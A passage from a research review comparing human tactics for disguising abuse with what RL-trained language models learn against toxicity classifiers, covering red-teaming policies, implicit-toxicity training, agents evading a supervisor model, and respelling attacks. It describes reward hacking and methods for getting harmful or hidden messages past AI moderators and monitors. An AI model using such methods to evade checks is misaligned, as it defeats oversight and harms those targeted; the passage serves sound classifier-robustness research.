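So a policy that has stopped insulting people probably still has the vocabulary to do it. This fits the formula, which makes toxic outputs rarer without reducing their probability to zero. If later training rewards mockery, the policy won't have to learn insults from scratch.

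### Training a policy to raise the score

Developers also use toxicity classifiers for red teaming, which means finding out what might make a model misbehave. In the automated version, a policy writes a prompt, the model under test (the target) replies, and a classifier scores the reply. Higher scores earn the policy more reward. Perez and colleagues trained policies this way in 2022. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) note that such policies had tended to settle on a few similar prompts, so they added a reward for variety among the prompts in each batch.

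Their first target was GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. They used one toxicity classifier as a stand-in for human judgement and trained a separate group of classifiers on its labels to provide the reward. The stand-in classified less than 1 percent of the target's ordinary sentences as toxic. With the policy's prompts, this rose to an average of 31 percent.

Many of the successful prompts were chains of repeated phrases, such as "people who tell women why people who tell women". They were milder than the replies they drew, and they mostly mentioned women, men, gay people or the police, subjects that often appear near abuse in GPT-2's training text. Someone trying to start a quarrel might choose the same subjects but would be unlikely to write such repetitive sentences.

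Without the reward for variety, the policy wrote prompts that consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and the stand-in classified none of the replies as toxic. The policy may have found false positives in the classifiers that provided its reward, or training may have got stuck.

The researchers' second experiment shows exploited false alarms more clearly, although it concerns truth and not toxicity. They trained policies to draw false statements from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and compared two classifiers as the reward. With a classifier trained on CREAK, an existing collection of true and false claims, the policy raised the share of replies classified as false from 61 to 95 percent, but the replies had no apparent tendency to be false. Many were violent or abusive text that made no factual claim. The classifier had to label such text either "true" or "false" because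 it had no other labels.

To train the other classifier, people labelled 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements as true, false or neither. The share of replies classified as false rose from 30 to 74 percent, and many of the replies concerned Republicans, Democrats, Barack Obama or Russia. Casper and colleagues regard this as a success because these are common subjects of misinformation.

Another possible explanation is that the policy found a subject, politics, on which the classifier had little training data and predicted "false" too often. Hardly any of the statements that people had labelled false were about politics. One mentioned Democrats, one mentioned Obama and none mentioned Republicans. The researchers suggest that the classifier had generalised well from other subjects, but many of the printed replies are too garbled to be clearly true or false.

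Someone trying to get an insult past a filter needs the classifier to miss harmful text, whereas a red-teaming policy gains when the classifier flags harmless text. The policy also has much less reason to vary its output, because it can repeat a meaningless prompt as long as the score stays high. The annotators who wrote hate speech to fool a classifier also reused sentence templates, but each of their texts still had to express hatred.

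### Why rewarding variety is not always enough

In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested several ways to keep prompts varied. One was a GFlowNet, a policy trained to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, rather than to maximize the average reward. A prompt with half the reward of another should then still appear half as often.

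Their reward combined the toxicity of the reply with the naturalness of the prompt, as scored by the starting model. They warn that too much weight on toxicity would probably lead the policy to produce unnatural prompts that exploit the classifier's mistakes, while too much on naturalness would lead to prompts that read well but draw no toxic replies. Since a good balance was hard to find, they added a second stage. They collected the prompts that scored well on both measures during training, then trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them, giving each prompt equal weight.

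They compared this with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method, and with PPO plus a reward for novelty. All the policies trained against Gemma 2B, a small Google model. The researchers then tried the same prompts on models that the policies had never encountered. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the researchers counted as successful:

| Method | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Starling 7B |
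|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98.5 | 0 | 90.8 | 0 |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GFlowNet | 11.6 | 5.2 | 43.6 | 20.8 |
| GFlowNet with the second stage | 85.2 | 27.4 | 66.6 | 67.2 |

REINFORCE converged on nearly identical prompts that drew toxic replies from Gemma 2B almost every time. The prompts worked on only one of the ten other models tested, Mistral 7B. The KL penalty in REINFORCE should have kept the prompts more varied, but it did not. PPO with the novelty reward never drew a toxic reply from Gemma 2B, probably because toxic replies were so rare at first that the policy could increase its reward only by making its prompts more unusual.

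The success rates depend on a classifier, so they could include false positives. For Gemma 2B, the classifier was Meta's Llama Guard, which received both the prompt and the reply, so a nasty prompt could make it flag a polite refusal. This is unlikely to explain REINFORCE's success, because a prompt that always triggered the classifier should have worked on the other models too, and REINFORCE failed on those. The policy must have found something specific to the replies of Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. People would need to read those replies to judge whether they were harmful.

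### Errors that come from the training set-up

Some rewards are wrong because of how the training code splits or converts text. People posting comments don't face this problem, so we can't use their tactics to predict how a policy will respond to it.

One such error comes from the limit on length. Welbl and colleagues point out that stopping after a fixed number of tokens can cut a word short, and what remains may look like a swear word, as with the first three letters of "assistance". The classifier then gives a high score to text that would have been harmless with the word complete. During training, a policy could respond by avoiding certain harmless words near the limit or by ending its sentences early. They recommend longer samples and removing any unfinished sentence before scoring. Perspective's scores also tended to agree better with human ratings on longer texts.

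Rewarding individual tokens means the classifier has to score unfinished text much more often. Li and colleagues reward each token by how much it changes the classifier's score, so the classifier scores the text again after every token. Most classifiers are trained on complete comments and might react strongly to a phrase that the next word would make harmless. The researchers checked this by comparing an ordinary classifier with one trained on unfinished text, and the two worked about equally well as rewards.

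Mismatched tokenisation could do more damage. Language models represent each token as a number, and the policy and the classifier often number tokens differently. The code should turn the policy's numbers back into text, then retokenise that text for the classifier. If it passes the numbers on directly, token 500 might stand for "kind" in the policy's vocabulary and "stupid" in the classifier's, so the policy would lose reward for writing "kind". The policy would learn to avoid some harmless words and might use some abusive ones more often, undisguised.

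A smaller mismatch can occur when a critic marks toxic passages, as in the experiment by Cao and colleagues, because the code has to match each marked passage to the policy's tokens. If the match is off by one token, part of the penalty for an insult falls on the word next to it. The text the policy then learns to write could look like deliberate evasion of the classifier, so it makes sense to check the code before comparing the text to human tactics.

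## What do models learn when the message must still get through?

A policy that earns reward only for low toxicity scores can drop the insult. Two experiments prevented this by also rewarding toxic meaning, and hidden insults became more common in both. However, the researchers had already trained both policies on toxic replies, and the rewards explicitly favoured indirect wording. The experiments are therefore good evidence that training can make a policy better at evasion, but weak evidence about whether a policy would start evading on its own.

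Other researchers gave language models a message to get past a censor and let them revise their own written strategies after each failure, without changing the models' weights.

### Two rewards for hidden toxicity

In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters. Their prompts came from BAD, a collection of conversations in which crowd workers tried to provoke chatbots into toxic replies. The researchers first fine-tuned LLaMA to imitate implicitly toxic replies written by GPT-3.5. They then used GPT-3.5 to sort the fine-tuned model's replies into harmless, openly toxic and implicitly toxic, and trained a reward model to prefer the implicitly toxic ones. Finally, they trained the policy with PPO, using as its reward the reward model's score minus a penalty that grew with the toxicity score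 from a small classifier trained on BAD. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the fine-tuned model.

Nearly 30 percent of the replies that GPT-3.5 labelled harmless were implicitly toxic, so the reward model learned to rank some well-hidden insults below more obvious ones. Wen and colleagues point out that this limits what the policy can learn, because it isn't rewarded for toxicity that GPT-3.5 can't detect.

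Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harder to Defend*, used a similar design in Chinese with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They first fine-tuned it on 12,242 toxic posts, each paired with a context invented by GPT-4o-mini. They then trained it using GRPO with a two-part reward. The first part was +1 if GPT-4o-mini classified the reply as safe and −1 if it classified the reply as toxic. The second was a quality score from 0 to 1 for keeping the harmful intent, expressing it indirectly, sounding natural and avoiding obvious toxic markers.

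If both parts counted equally, a harmless reply would earn 1, an open insult about −1, and a perfectly hidden insult 2. Without the quality score, the harmless reply and the hidden insult would earn the same.

GPT-4o-mini also gave the quality score, so one model acted as both reader and censor. As the reader, it received the context and a description of what to look for, but as the censor it saw only the reply. A policy could therefore earn the full reward with a reply that is insulting only in context. The reader in the experiment by Fillies and colleagues had no such extra information.

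### Taking away the reward for toxic meaning

Both teams tested what happens when part of the reward is missing. The table shows Wen and colleagues' results. Human annotators decided which replies were toxic, and the evasion rate is the average over five classifiers. The last column is the product of the previous two, which is the share of all replies that were toxic and missed by a typical classifier.

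| Training after the first fine-tuning | Toxic replies | Average evasion rate | Toxic and missed, out of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 76.7% | 41% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of five replies | 55.2% | 79.1% | 44% |
| PPO, classifier penalty only | 20.9% | 86.3% | 18% |
| PPO, preference for implied toxicity only | 54.6% | 81.8% | 45% |
| PPO, both | 58.8% | 86.6% | 51% |

With the classifier penalty alone, only 21 percent of replies were toxic, compared with 54 percent before reinforcement learning and 59 percent with the full reward. The evasion rate still rose by almost 10 points, to nearly the same level as with the full reward. That rate alone does not show that the penalty-only policy wrote far fewer hidden insults than the starting model, while the full-reward policy wrote more.

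The result in Chinese was more extreme. When Kang and colleagues rewarded only evasion, human annotators found 9.6 percent of the outputs toxic, compared with 53 percent before reinforcement learning and 77.5 percent with the full reward. The researchers explain that a policy trained this way can get past the classifier by giving abnormal, irrelevant or nearly meaningless replies, which is reward hacking without evasion. So few toxic replies remained that the researchers didn't calculate an evasion rate.

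These comparisons are the most direct test so far of the first of the three conditions for learned evasion, that toxic meaning must itself earn reward. The test is demanding because both policies had just been trained to write toxic replies, yet they mostly stopped writing them when only evasion was rewarded.

The balance between the two parts of the reward also affects what the policy learns. Wen and colleagues found that strengthening the classifier penalty increased evasion up to a point, without making toxic replies much rarer. Beyond that point, the policy began to write harmless replies instead, even though the reward model still scored implied toxicity higher. Evasion of the BAD classifier also rose and then fell as the researchers strengthened the KL penalty, and they attribute the low evasion under a weak penalty to over-optimisation.

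In the Chinese experiment, adding the evasion reward to the quality score raised the share of toxic outputs from 52.8 to 77.5 percent. This result is harder to explain, because harmless replies also get past the classifier, so the evasion reward should, if anything, have made toxic replies rarer. Kang and colleagues credit the combination of the two rewards but don't say why it would have this effect. If each figure comes from a single training run, chance may explain part of the increase.

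### How much did reinforcement learning add?

The next table compares evasion rates before and after reinforcement learning. The last column shows the rates with the separate respelling step that Kang and colleagues applied afterwards.

| Experiment | Classifier | Before | After | After respelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Trained on BAD (used in the reward) | 64.3% | 90.2% | – |
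| | Trained on ToxiGen | 69.1% | 82.5% | – |
| | Davinci003, an older OpenAI language model | 58.3% | 62.9% | – |
| | OpenAI's moderation service | 94.6% | 97.8% | – |
| | Perspective | 97.0% | 99.6% | – |
| Kang and colleagues | Tencent's moderation service | 84.1% | 90.3% | 91.8% |
| | Baidu's moderation service | 83.7% | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 79.2% | 78.7% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 67.5% | 68.8% |
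| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.2% | 64.9% | 67.8% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 34.2% | 41.8% | 41.6% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 32.6% | 44.8% | 46.7% |
| | Average of the seven | 59.5% | 68.4% | 69.5% |

In the English experiment, misses increased by far the most on the classifier that supplied the penalty. Wen and colleagues conclude that the effect carries over to classifiers the policy never trained against, because all of them missed more. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. On the 311 test prompts, the starting model wrote 168 toxic replies and the trained policy wrote 183. The ToxiGen classifier missed 116 of the 168 and 151 of the 183, an increase that is probably not due to chance. Davinci003 missed 98 and 115, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Perspective and OpenAI's service already missed nearly everything, so they had little room to get worse.

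The Chinese experiment is better evidence for carry-over. None of its seven classifiers was used in training, yet the miss rate of every one rose afterwards, by 6 to 12 points. The samples were also larger, with 725 toxic replies before training and 1,055 after, from the same 1,361 contexts.

Hidden toxicity rose mostly because more replies were toxic, rather than because they were better hidden. Before reinforcement learning, about 32 percent of all Chinese replies were toxic and missed by a typical classifier. Afterwards, about 53 percent were. If the classifier had kept missing 59.5 percent of toxic replies, the increase in toxic replies would still have raised the figure to 46 percent, which is two thirds of the total rise.

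The evasion reward didn't produce all of the improvement in hiding either. On GPT-5.4, Claude and Qwen3-8B, the average evasion rate rose from 47.9 to 53.1 percent when Kang and colleagues rewarded quality alone, and to 59.1 percent when they added the evasion reward. Nearly half of the gain came from rewarding indirect, natural replies, without feedback from a classifier the policy had to beat.

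The measured rates probably overstate how well the Chinese replies were hidden. Human annotators considered the context when judging harm, but the classifiers received only the reply. In one printed example, the context is a question about whether female graduates face discrimination when looking for work, and the policy's reply is that "they" only took the prettiest student. It is hard to tell what the reply is about without the question. The crowd workers in the experiment by Dinan and colleagues exploited the same weakness.

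### Larger policies and larger classifiers

Wen and colleagues repeated their experiment with models from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, using the same data. Evasion rates rose steadily with model size, and reinforcement learning increased them at every size. The 13-billion-parameter model also wrote the largest share of toxic replies.

To find out why, the researchers labelled the rhetorical devices in the toxic replies that the smallest and largest trained models gave to 50 prompts. The small model averaged 0.89 devices per reply, and 65 percent of them were sarcasm. The large model averaged 1.40, of which 35 percent were sarcasm, 27 percent circumlocution, 19 percent euphemism and 13 percent antithesis (setting two opposed ideas side by side). The sample is small, but the result fits the researchers' guess that larger models learn more ways of being indirect from their training text.

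A larger classifier did not reliably help. Kang and colleagues tested Qwen3 classifiers with 4 to 32 billion parameters and found that the 14-billion version performed worst on every kind of text. It missed 42 percent of the toxic posts in public test sets and 65 percent of the policy's respelled replies. The 32-billion version did better on the public posts but still missed 51 percent of the respelled replies. These classifiers are all language models following a short instruction, so we can infer little from the results about how size would affect a classifier trained specifically on toxicity.

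### Which tactics did the policies use?

The English policy mostly made its unkind remarks in a polite or sympathetic tone. For example, when a user mentioned enjoying landscape painting, the policy replied that it was nice and "a great way to escape reality". Many replies combined several devices, such as a rhetorical question followed by sarcasm. The policy had not settled on a single insult. The share of distinct four-word sequences fell only slightly, from 0.91 before reinforcement learning to 0.85 after it.

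The Chinese-language model changed in a similar way. When prompted about someone who keeps finding fault in a comment section, it called such people annoying nitpickers before reinforcement learning. Afterward, it said the person was only showing everyone what "ineffective speech" looks like. Human raters found the model's replies more indirect after training (up from 3.47 to 4.00 out of 5) and more natural (up from 3.95 to 4.20).

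Training helped toxic replies evade detection most where the harm was already indirect. For contexts derived from sarcastic posts, GPT-5.4 missed 60 percent of the toxic replies before reinforcement learning and 83 percent after. Its miss rate rose from 36 to 60 percent for contexts derived from stereotypes, but only from 44 to 51 percent for those derived from direct attacks.

Kang and colleagues used other models for surface disguise. They fine-tuned four small rewriters on pairs of plain and disguised text, and each learned one technique: sound-alike characters, swapped characters, a mixture of simplified and traditional characters, or emoji. In the remark above, one rewriter replaced the last character of the word for "speech" with the character for "salt", which sounds the same.

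This respelling step raised average evasion by only about one point and made the text less natural, lowering its naturalness rating from 4.20 to 3.59. On the four classifiers with separate results, average evasion was 64.1 percent before respelling. Sound-alikes raised it to 68.1 percent, swapped characters and mixed scripts raised it to about 65 percent, and emoji lowered it to 63.6 percent.

When an untrained version of the same small model respelled the replies, average evasion on three classifiers was 45.4 percent, compared with 59.1 percent for the unaltered replies. Kang and colleagues suggest that the untrained model often failed to apply the right change or lost the original meaning.

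Reinforcement learning had left few openly abusive words to respell, so this result doesn't show that respelling is useless. The researchers did not report how much the rewriters would have helped the blunter replies from before reinforcement learning.

### The researchers supplied the tactics

LLaMA first learned to imitate replies that GPT-3.5 had written under instructions suggesting euphemism, circumlocution, sarcasm and metaphor. Reinforcement learning then favoured the replies that best satisfied the reward. When Wen and colleagues later counted the devices in the policies' replies, those four made up 84 percent of the largest policy's devices and all of the smallest policy's. The policy may have found new ways to combine the devices, but it had started with most of them.

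Kang and colleagues gave their policy even more direction. They prompted it to express itself implicitly, with sarcasm, veiled criticism and condescension as examples, and to avoid profanity and direct insults. The quality score rewarded the same things. Other models learned respelling separately, from worked examples.

So neither experiment shows a policy finding a human tactic unprompted. They also provide little evidence about whether reinforcement learning would favour respelling over implied toxicity if a policy could use either. The Chinese policy was probably trained on some respelled insults, because about a fifth of its first training set came from a collection built to test altered spellings. But a respelled reply would usually have read less naturally, which would have lowered its quality reward.

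In *Detection Avoidance Techniques for Large Language Models*, Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2025) trained policies to get past detectors of machine-written text. They constrained the reward so that the policies would not learn trivial tricks such as adding special characters. This makes sense if the aim is fluent text, but it means we can't tell whether a policy would have found those tricks.

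### Retraining classifiers on the outputs

Both teams used their policies' outputs to train better classifiers. Wen and colleagues added 4,000 toxic replies, half from GPT-3.5 and half from the trained policy, to the BAD collection and fine-tuned a small classifier on the result. The table gives the share of toxic texts that each classifier caught:

| Classifier | Toxic texts from BAD | Toxic replies from GPT-3.5 | Toxic replies from the trained policy |
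|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on BAD only | 75.2% | 35.9% | 9.8% |
| Davinci003 | 70.6% | 41.5% | 37.2% |
| Trained on BAD and GPT-3.5's replies | 76.3% | 80.1% | 71.6% |
| Trained on BAD and both kinds of reply | 78.2% | 82.3% | 78.7% |

The new classifier caught 79 percent of the policy's toxic replies, compared with 10 percent for the old one. A classifier trained only on GPT-3.5's replies caught 72 percent, so most of the improvement didn't require reinforcement learning. Adding the policy's own outputs contributed about 7 points. This makes sense if the policy was mainly refining what it had learned from GPT-3.5.

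The researchers don't report false alarm rates for these classifiers. A classifier trained on thousands of extra toxic texts might simply label more texts toxic, including harmless ones. The researchers also tested the new classifier on a policy that had learned to beat the old one, but did not train that policy further against the new classifier.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their generated toxic texts together with harmless posts from public collections. They then tested it on five public Chinese test sets, each with 1,000 toxic and 500 harmless posts, and its accuracy averaged 92.0 percent. The same model reached 90.8 percent when trained on a mixture of the five public collections, and at most 86.7 percent when trained on only one.

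The gain was uneven. With the generated texts instead of the public mixture, accuracy rose from 84.9 to 93.7 percent on one cyberbullying test set but fell from 98.5 to 94.5 percent on the test set that focuses on altered spellings. Although the generated texts included respellings, they were evidently weaker preparation for this test than the public examples.

All the toxic training examples were machine-made and all the harmless ones came from public data, so the classifier could have learned to recognise machine-written text instead of toxicity. Its good results on the public posts suggest that it didn't. However, these tests don't show how many of the policy's own replies the new classifier would catch, which is what Wen and colleagues measured.

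### Agents that pass a message under a censor

A language model can also try to evade a censor without any training. In these simulations, researchers tell a model to get information past a supervisor, and the model writes itself new advice after each attempt. Its weights don't change, so it would lose any tactic it had learned if someone deleted the advice. It can learn much faster than a policy in training. An agent that reads why its message failed can switch to metaphor on the next attempt, whereas reinforcement learning can't reinforce metaphor until the policy samples it.

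Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation*, had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents talk to one another. A keyword filter and then a GPT-3.5 supervisor checked each message. In two of the three scenarios, a violation ended the conversation, and the supervisor identified the offending text and gave its reason. The agents used this record to write rules for avoiding detection. If a conversation passed the checks, an interview tested what each agent had understood, and the agents wrote advice on making themselves clearer. A plan for the next conversation combined the rules with this advice.

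In the first scenario, two agents each had to convey a number between 1 and 100 to the other, while the supervisor banned anything related to numbers. The agent with 58 described a balanced seesaw, which suggests a number near 50. The agent with 32 described standing at the edge of a mountain, which gives little indication of the number. Both descriptions got past the supervisor, but the agents consistently guessed 58 more accurately than 32. Conversations lasted longer as the rounds went on, and GPT-3.5 took until round 17 to reach the level that GPT-4 reached by round 7.

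The second scenario was an illegal pet sale. A buyer had to convey which animal they wanted (a parrot, a cat or a lizard), and the seller had to convey the time, the place and the people involved. One buyer asked for a colourful "canvas" that could produce melodious tunes. GPT-4 agents reliably evaded the supervisor after about 10 rounds, and GPT-3.5 agents after about 25. The seller's details often got through even when the buyer's request did not, because the supervisor was screening for references to pets, and a time and a place are not suspicious by themselves.

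In the third, four agents discussed the release of treated water from a damaged nuclear plant and had to get ten replies past the supervisor. In the first round, GPT-3.5 needed 102 attempts and GPT-4 needed 27. After ten rounds of revision, the averages were about 27 for GPT-3.5 and 12 for GPT-4. GPT-4 gradually moved to metaphor and analogy, such as a navigator in unfamiliar waters. GPT-3.5 kept writing literally but avoided naming the subject. Both still often failed to make their positions clear.

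GPT-4 had an advantage partly because its supervisor was always the weaker GPT-3.5. The supervisor also kept the same standards throughout and explained its decisions in detail that moderators rarely give. The hidden information was mostly harmless, so the agents were not evading in the strict sense.

A follow-up study, *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (Cai, Ishimizu and colleagues, 2025), gave stronger evidence for these trends, using four models and 15 trials of 50 rounds. It also added a genetic algorithm, which keeps the more successful strategies, combines them and introduces random changes. The strategies were written advice, and a language model combined and changed them. The agents again became better at avoiding the supervisor and at conveying information, with temporary dips along the way. Results were worse without the genetic algorithm,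 particularly over many rounds, so part of the improvement depended on a search procedure that the researchers had designed.

The researchers also asked 40 people about the dialogues and strategies, and their answers supported the simulation's relevance to real social media. This is a useful check on plausibility, but people can find a disguise believable without ever having used it. Unlike people, the agents rarely invented code words. Two agents that can talk only under supervision have no private way to agree on what a code word means, so describing the thing indirectly is easier.

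### Starting from real human disguises

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui et al., 2026) began with tactics that people had actually used. The researchers collected 5,002 Chinese texts that moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms had missed until users reported them. Professional moderators recorded what each text really meant and how its writer had disguised it. The researchers then sorted the texts into 229 groups with similar meanings and disguises.

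Each group started with a written strategy based on its texts. A language model rewrote the texts according to the strategy, the classifier judged the rewrites, and a second step checked each one against the original to see whether the harmful meaning was still recognisable. The model then revised the strategy and tried again, for 12 rounds. Only rewrites that got past the classifier scored, and those that better preserved the meaning scored higher. This scoring is much like the product of readability and evasion that Fillies and colleagues proposed for human writers.

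After 12 rounds, an average of 80.3 percent of the rewrites got past seven leading language models while remaining readable. The success rate ranged from 73.0 percent against Gemini 3.1 Pro to 88.8 percent against GLM 5.1, a Chinese model. Abuse was the hardest content to hide, with an average success rate of 62.5 percent, compared with 91.7 percent for pornographic content. Against GPT-5.5, the rate was 46.8 percent for abuse and 97.7 percent for gambling and fraud.

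These numbers don't measure how much the agents discovered, because every text had already fooled a real platform and each strategy began with a human tactic. The score also couldn't fall from one round to the next, because the program discarded any new strategy that didn't improve it. When the automatic check found the harmful meaning recognisable, human annotators agreed in about 84 percent of cases.

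Jian and colleagues also fine-tuned three smaller classifiers on a fixed set of moderation data from real platforms. The share of successful rewrites fell from 92.2 to 89.1 percent for one classifier, but rose slightly for the other two, from 91.2 to 91.4 percent and from 90.6 to 92.5 percent. Wen and colleagues obtained a large gain, but their new classifier had to recognise a fixed set of replies that resembled its training examples, while here the rewriting model could keep adjusting its strategy to each fine-tuned classifier.

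## How well does the human record predict what policies do?

The most direct comparison of human and machine disguises covers only respellings, and none of the attack programs it tested learned by reinforcement learning. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected respellings that people had posted online, then checked how many of the respellings made by three attack programs people also used. People used about half of one program's respellings and almost none of the other two's.

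### Respellings from people and from programs

To find respellings automatically, the researchers adapted Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames by sound. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and replaces each remaining consonant with a digit for its sound group, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. The adapted version keeps more of the opening letters and treats "0" as "o" and "@" as "a". If two strings have the same code and nearly the same spelling, like "republican" and "republikan", it treats them as the same word. The researchers applied the method to 18 million sentences from social media, Wikipedia, news comments and search queries, and found more than 600,000 respellings.

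The attack programs follow fixed rules. VIPER adds accents to letters, DeepWordBug substitutes look-alike characters, and TextBugger mostly imitates typing errors. Le and colleagues had each program respell five common swear words in every way it could, then counted how many of the resulting spellings at least 50 Reddit commenters had used.

They also tested the respellings on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that they had trained to recognise abuse. The attacker found the words that contributed most to a text's toxicity score and replaced them, one at a time, with whichever respelling lowered the score most. Some tests added three normalisers, which removed accents, replaced look-alike characters and corrected spelling. The success rates below are averages over three test sets:

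| Source of respellings | In use on Reddit | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with normalisers | BERT | BERT with normalisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 44% | 2% | 58% | 2% |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | almost 100% | 11% | 7% | 11% |
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 79% | 64% | 83% | 69% |
| People | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 85% | 84% | 75% | 63% |

The normalisers cut VIPER's success against RoBERTa from almost 100 percent to under 20 percent on every test set, because a rule that only adds accents is easy to reverse. VIPER never worked well against BERT, which removes accents by itself. Respellings from people still succeeded about 74 percent of the time, averaged over both classifiers, compared with 66 percent for TextBugger.

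People's lead over the programs comes entirely from the results against RoBERTa, which distinguishes capitals from small letters. People often change the capitalisation of a word, as in "democRATs", and the programs don't. TextBugger did slightly better than people against the BERT classifier, which ignores capitals. So the human respellings were not harder to normalise in general.

The share of respellings found in use also depends on where one looks. When Le and colleagues searched 34 million news comments for respellings of about 3,000 offensive words, the share found fell to 7 percent for TextBugger and 56 percent for the human collection. The human collection had an advantage in both searches because some of it came from Reddit and news comments.

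People who saw a toxic comment with two disguised versions, one using human respellings and one using TextBugger's, tended to say that the human version kept the meaning better and was more likely to have come from a person. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and higher scores favour the human respellings, crowd workers averaged 0.82 for meaning and 0.71 for seeming human, while professional annotators averaged 0.75 and 0.70. Each average comes from only about 50 comparisons. Participants found "faiilure" easier to understand than "faioure", for example, and some recognised spellings like "ign0rant" from Reddit or YouTube.

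Training a classifier on human respellings helped much less against an attacker that could also use machine-made ones. Le and colleagues retrained BERT on respellings from the 34 million news comments, which they had kept separate from the main collection. Attacks using only human respellings had succeeded 71–82 percent of the time, depending on the test set, and this fell to 30–41 percent. When the attacker could also use TextBugger's machine-made respellings, its success rate fell only from 82 to 72 percent on toxic comments and from 88 to 67 percent on cyberbullying. A wider choice of respellings would help any attacker, but the classifier had probably also learned little about respellings that people don't use.

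The gap was wider for a classifier that received only the sound code of each word. Human respellings evaded it at most 15 percent of the time, partly because the researchers had used nearly the same codes to find those respellings. The mixed attack evaded it 86 percent of the time on toxic comments and 92 percent on cyberbullying. People usually keep the sound of a word so that others can read it, but an attack program doesn't have to.

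A policy should match people more closely than these programs do. The programs choose from a list of edits regardless of how common they are. A policy is first trained on human text, so it is far more likely to write "id1ot" than to put a rare accent on the "i". This makes the near-zero figures for VIPER and DeepWordBug a poor guide to what a policy will do, though they show that a spelling nobody uses can fool a classifier just as well as a familiar one.

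### Later tests

Ye, Le and Lee (2023) built the *NoisyHate* test set from the collected respellings. In toxic comments, they replaced a word that mattered to a classifier's decision with a respelling from the collection. Crowd workers checked the results, because matching by sound can pair unrelated words, such as "maim" and "mam". The workers approved 1,339 of 1,707 sentences.

At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective missed 19 percent of the original comments and 33 percent of the disguised ones. A BERT classifier missed 44 percent of the disguised comments. These losses are moderate compared with those in the earlier study, where the attacker could alter many words and test every change.

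Le and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on Perspective, using 200 toxic comments. Perspective caught 95 percent of the originals and 82 percent after random human respellings replaced half of each comment. It caught only 12 percent when the attacker tested human and TextBugger respellings and kept the ones that worked. (The researchers call these figures precision, but since all the comments were toxic, they must be the share caught.) Because the last test also added TextBugger respellings, we can't tell how much of the further drop came from choosing the ones that worked. Still, a policy in training is more like the attacker that tests its changes than one that respells words at random.

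People also respell some words for reasons that a toxicity reward doesn't measure. The crowd workers were most likely to approve capitals that reveal a second word, as in "repubLIEcans", and accepted 89 percent of those sentences. People write such spellings partly as a joke, and a policy gets no reward for being funny. It might copy them from its training text, but reinforcement learning would favour them only if they lowered the toxicity score.

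A respelling's past success may not predict whether it works against a current classifier. In 2017, changing "idiot" to "idiiot" in one comment cut its Perspective score from 0.84 to 0.20. When Ye and colleagues tested the same altered comment in 2022, it scored 0.88.

Newer attack programs often write text that could pass for human. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) ran 25 attack methods, some of which replaced whole words, and collected about 937,000 disguised texts. Human raters judged a sample of 200 and found that a person could plausibly have written 80 percent of them and that 89 percent were still toxic. Some attacks got past the classifier only by removing the insult, for example by turning "incompetent idiots" into "capable geeks".

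### Tactic by tactic

No similar head-to-head test exists for the other tactics, so the next table compares what people do with what policies did in the training experiments. "Found unprompted" means nobody asked for the behaviour or gave the policy examples of it.

| Behaviour | People | Trained policies | How the policies came to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, euphemism, circumlocution, metaphor | Yes | Yes | Taught through instructions or imitation |
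| Antithesis, rhetorical questions | Yes | Yes | Probably imitated |
| Leaving part of the insult to the context | Yes | Yes | Rewarded explicitly |
| Respellings, sound-alikes, emoji | Yes | Reported only for separate rewriting models | Taught with worked examples |
| Code words | Yes | No evidence | – |
| Splitting a message into parts | Yes | No evidence | – |
| Images, gestures, whispering | Yes | No evidence | – |
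| Changing tactics after a block | Yes | Yes, on mathematics problems | Researchers had planted the alternatives |
| Repeating one successful template | Yes | Yes, in red teaming | Found unprompted |
| Writing something harmless | Leaves little trace | Yes, the usual result | Found unprompted |
| Moving to a bland subject | Leaves little trace | Yes | Found unprompted |
| Gibberish or endless repetition | No | Yes, especially without a KL penalty | Found unprompted |
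| Setting off false alarms on purpose | No | Yes, when high scores earn the reward | Found unprompted |

The researchers' instructions named all the human disguises that trained policies used, except antithesis and rhetorical questions. Wen and colleagues had also invited "other figurative language", and GPT-3.5, which wrote their example replies, used both devices in replies printed in the paper, so the policy most likely copied them from GPT-3.5.

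Relying on context has an even clearer source, since Kang and colleagues told the judge to reserve the top quality score for replies that look close to normal comments and are recognisable as attacks only in context.

By contrast, policies found most of the non-human behaviours by themselves. None of these experiments rewarded a policy for getting an insult past a classifier while leaving the method entirely open, so the results don't rule out that policies can find human disguises too.

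The human record is also incomplete, because collections of disguised insults leave out people who delete a rude comment before posting it or rewrite it politely. Faced with a filter, people may therefore give up the insult far more often than the record suggests, and in that respect they may be more like policies than the table implies.

The policies didn't use some human tactics because they had no way to. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes users who convey a romantic view of frailty through pictures of deer and fawns or altered song lyrics. A policy that only writes text for a classifier that only receives text can't do that.

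### Why the two records might match

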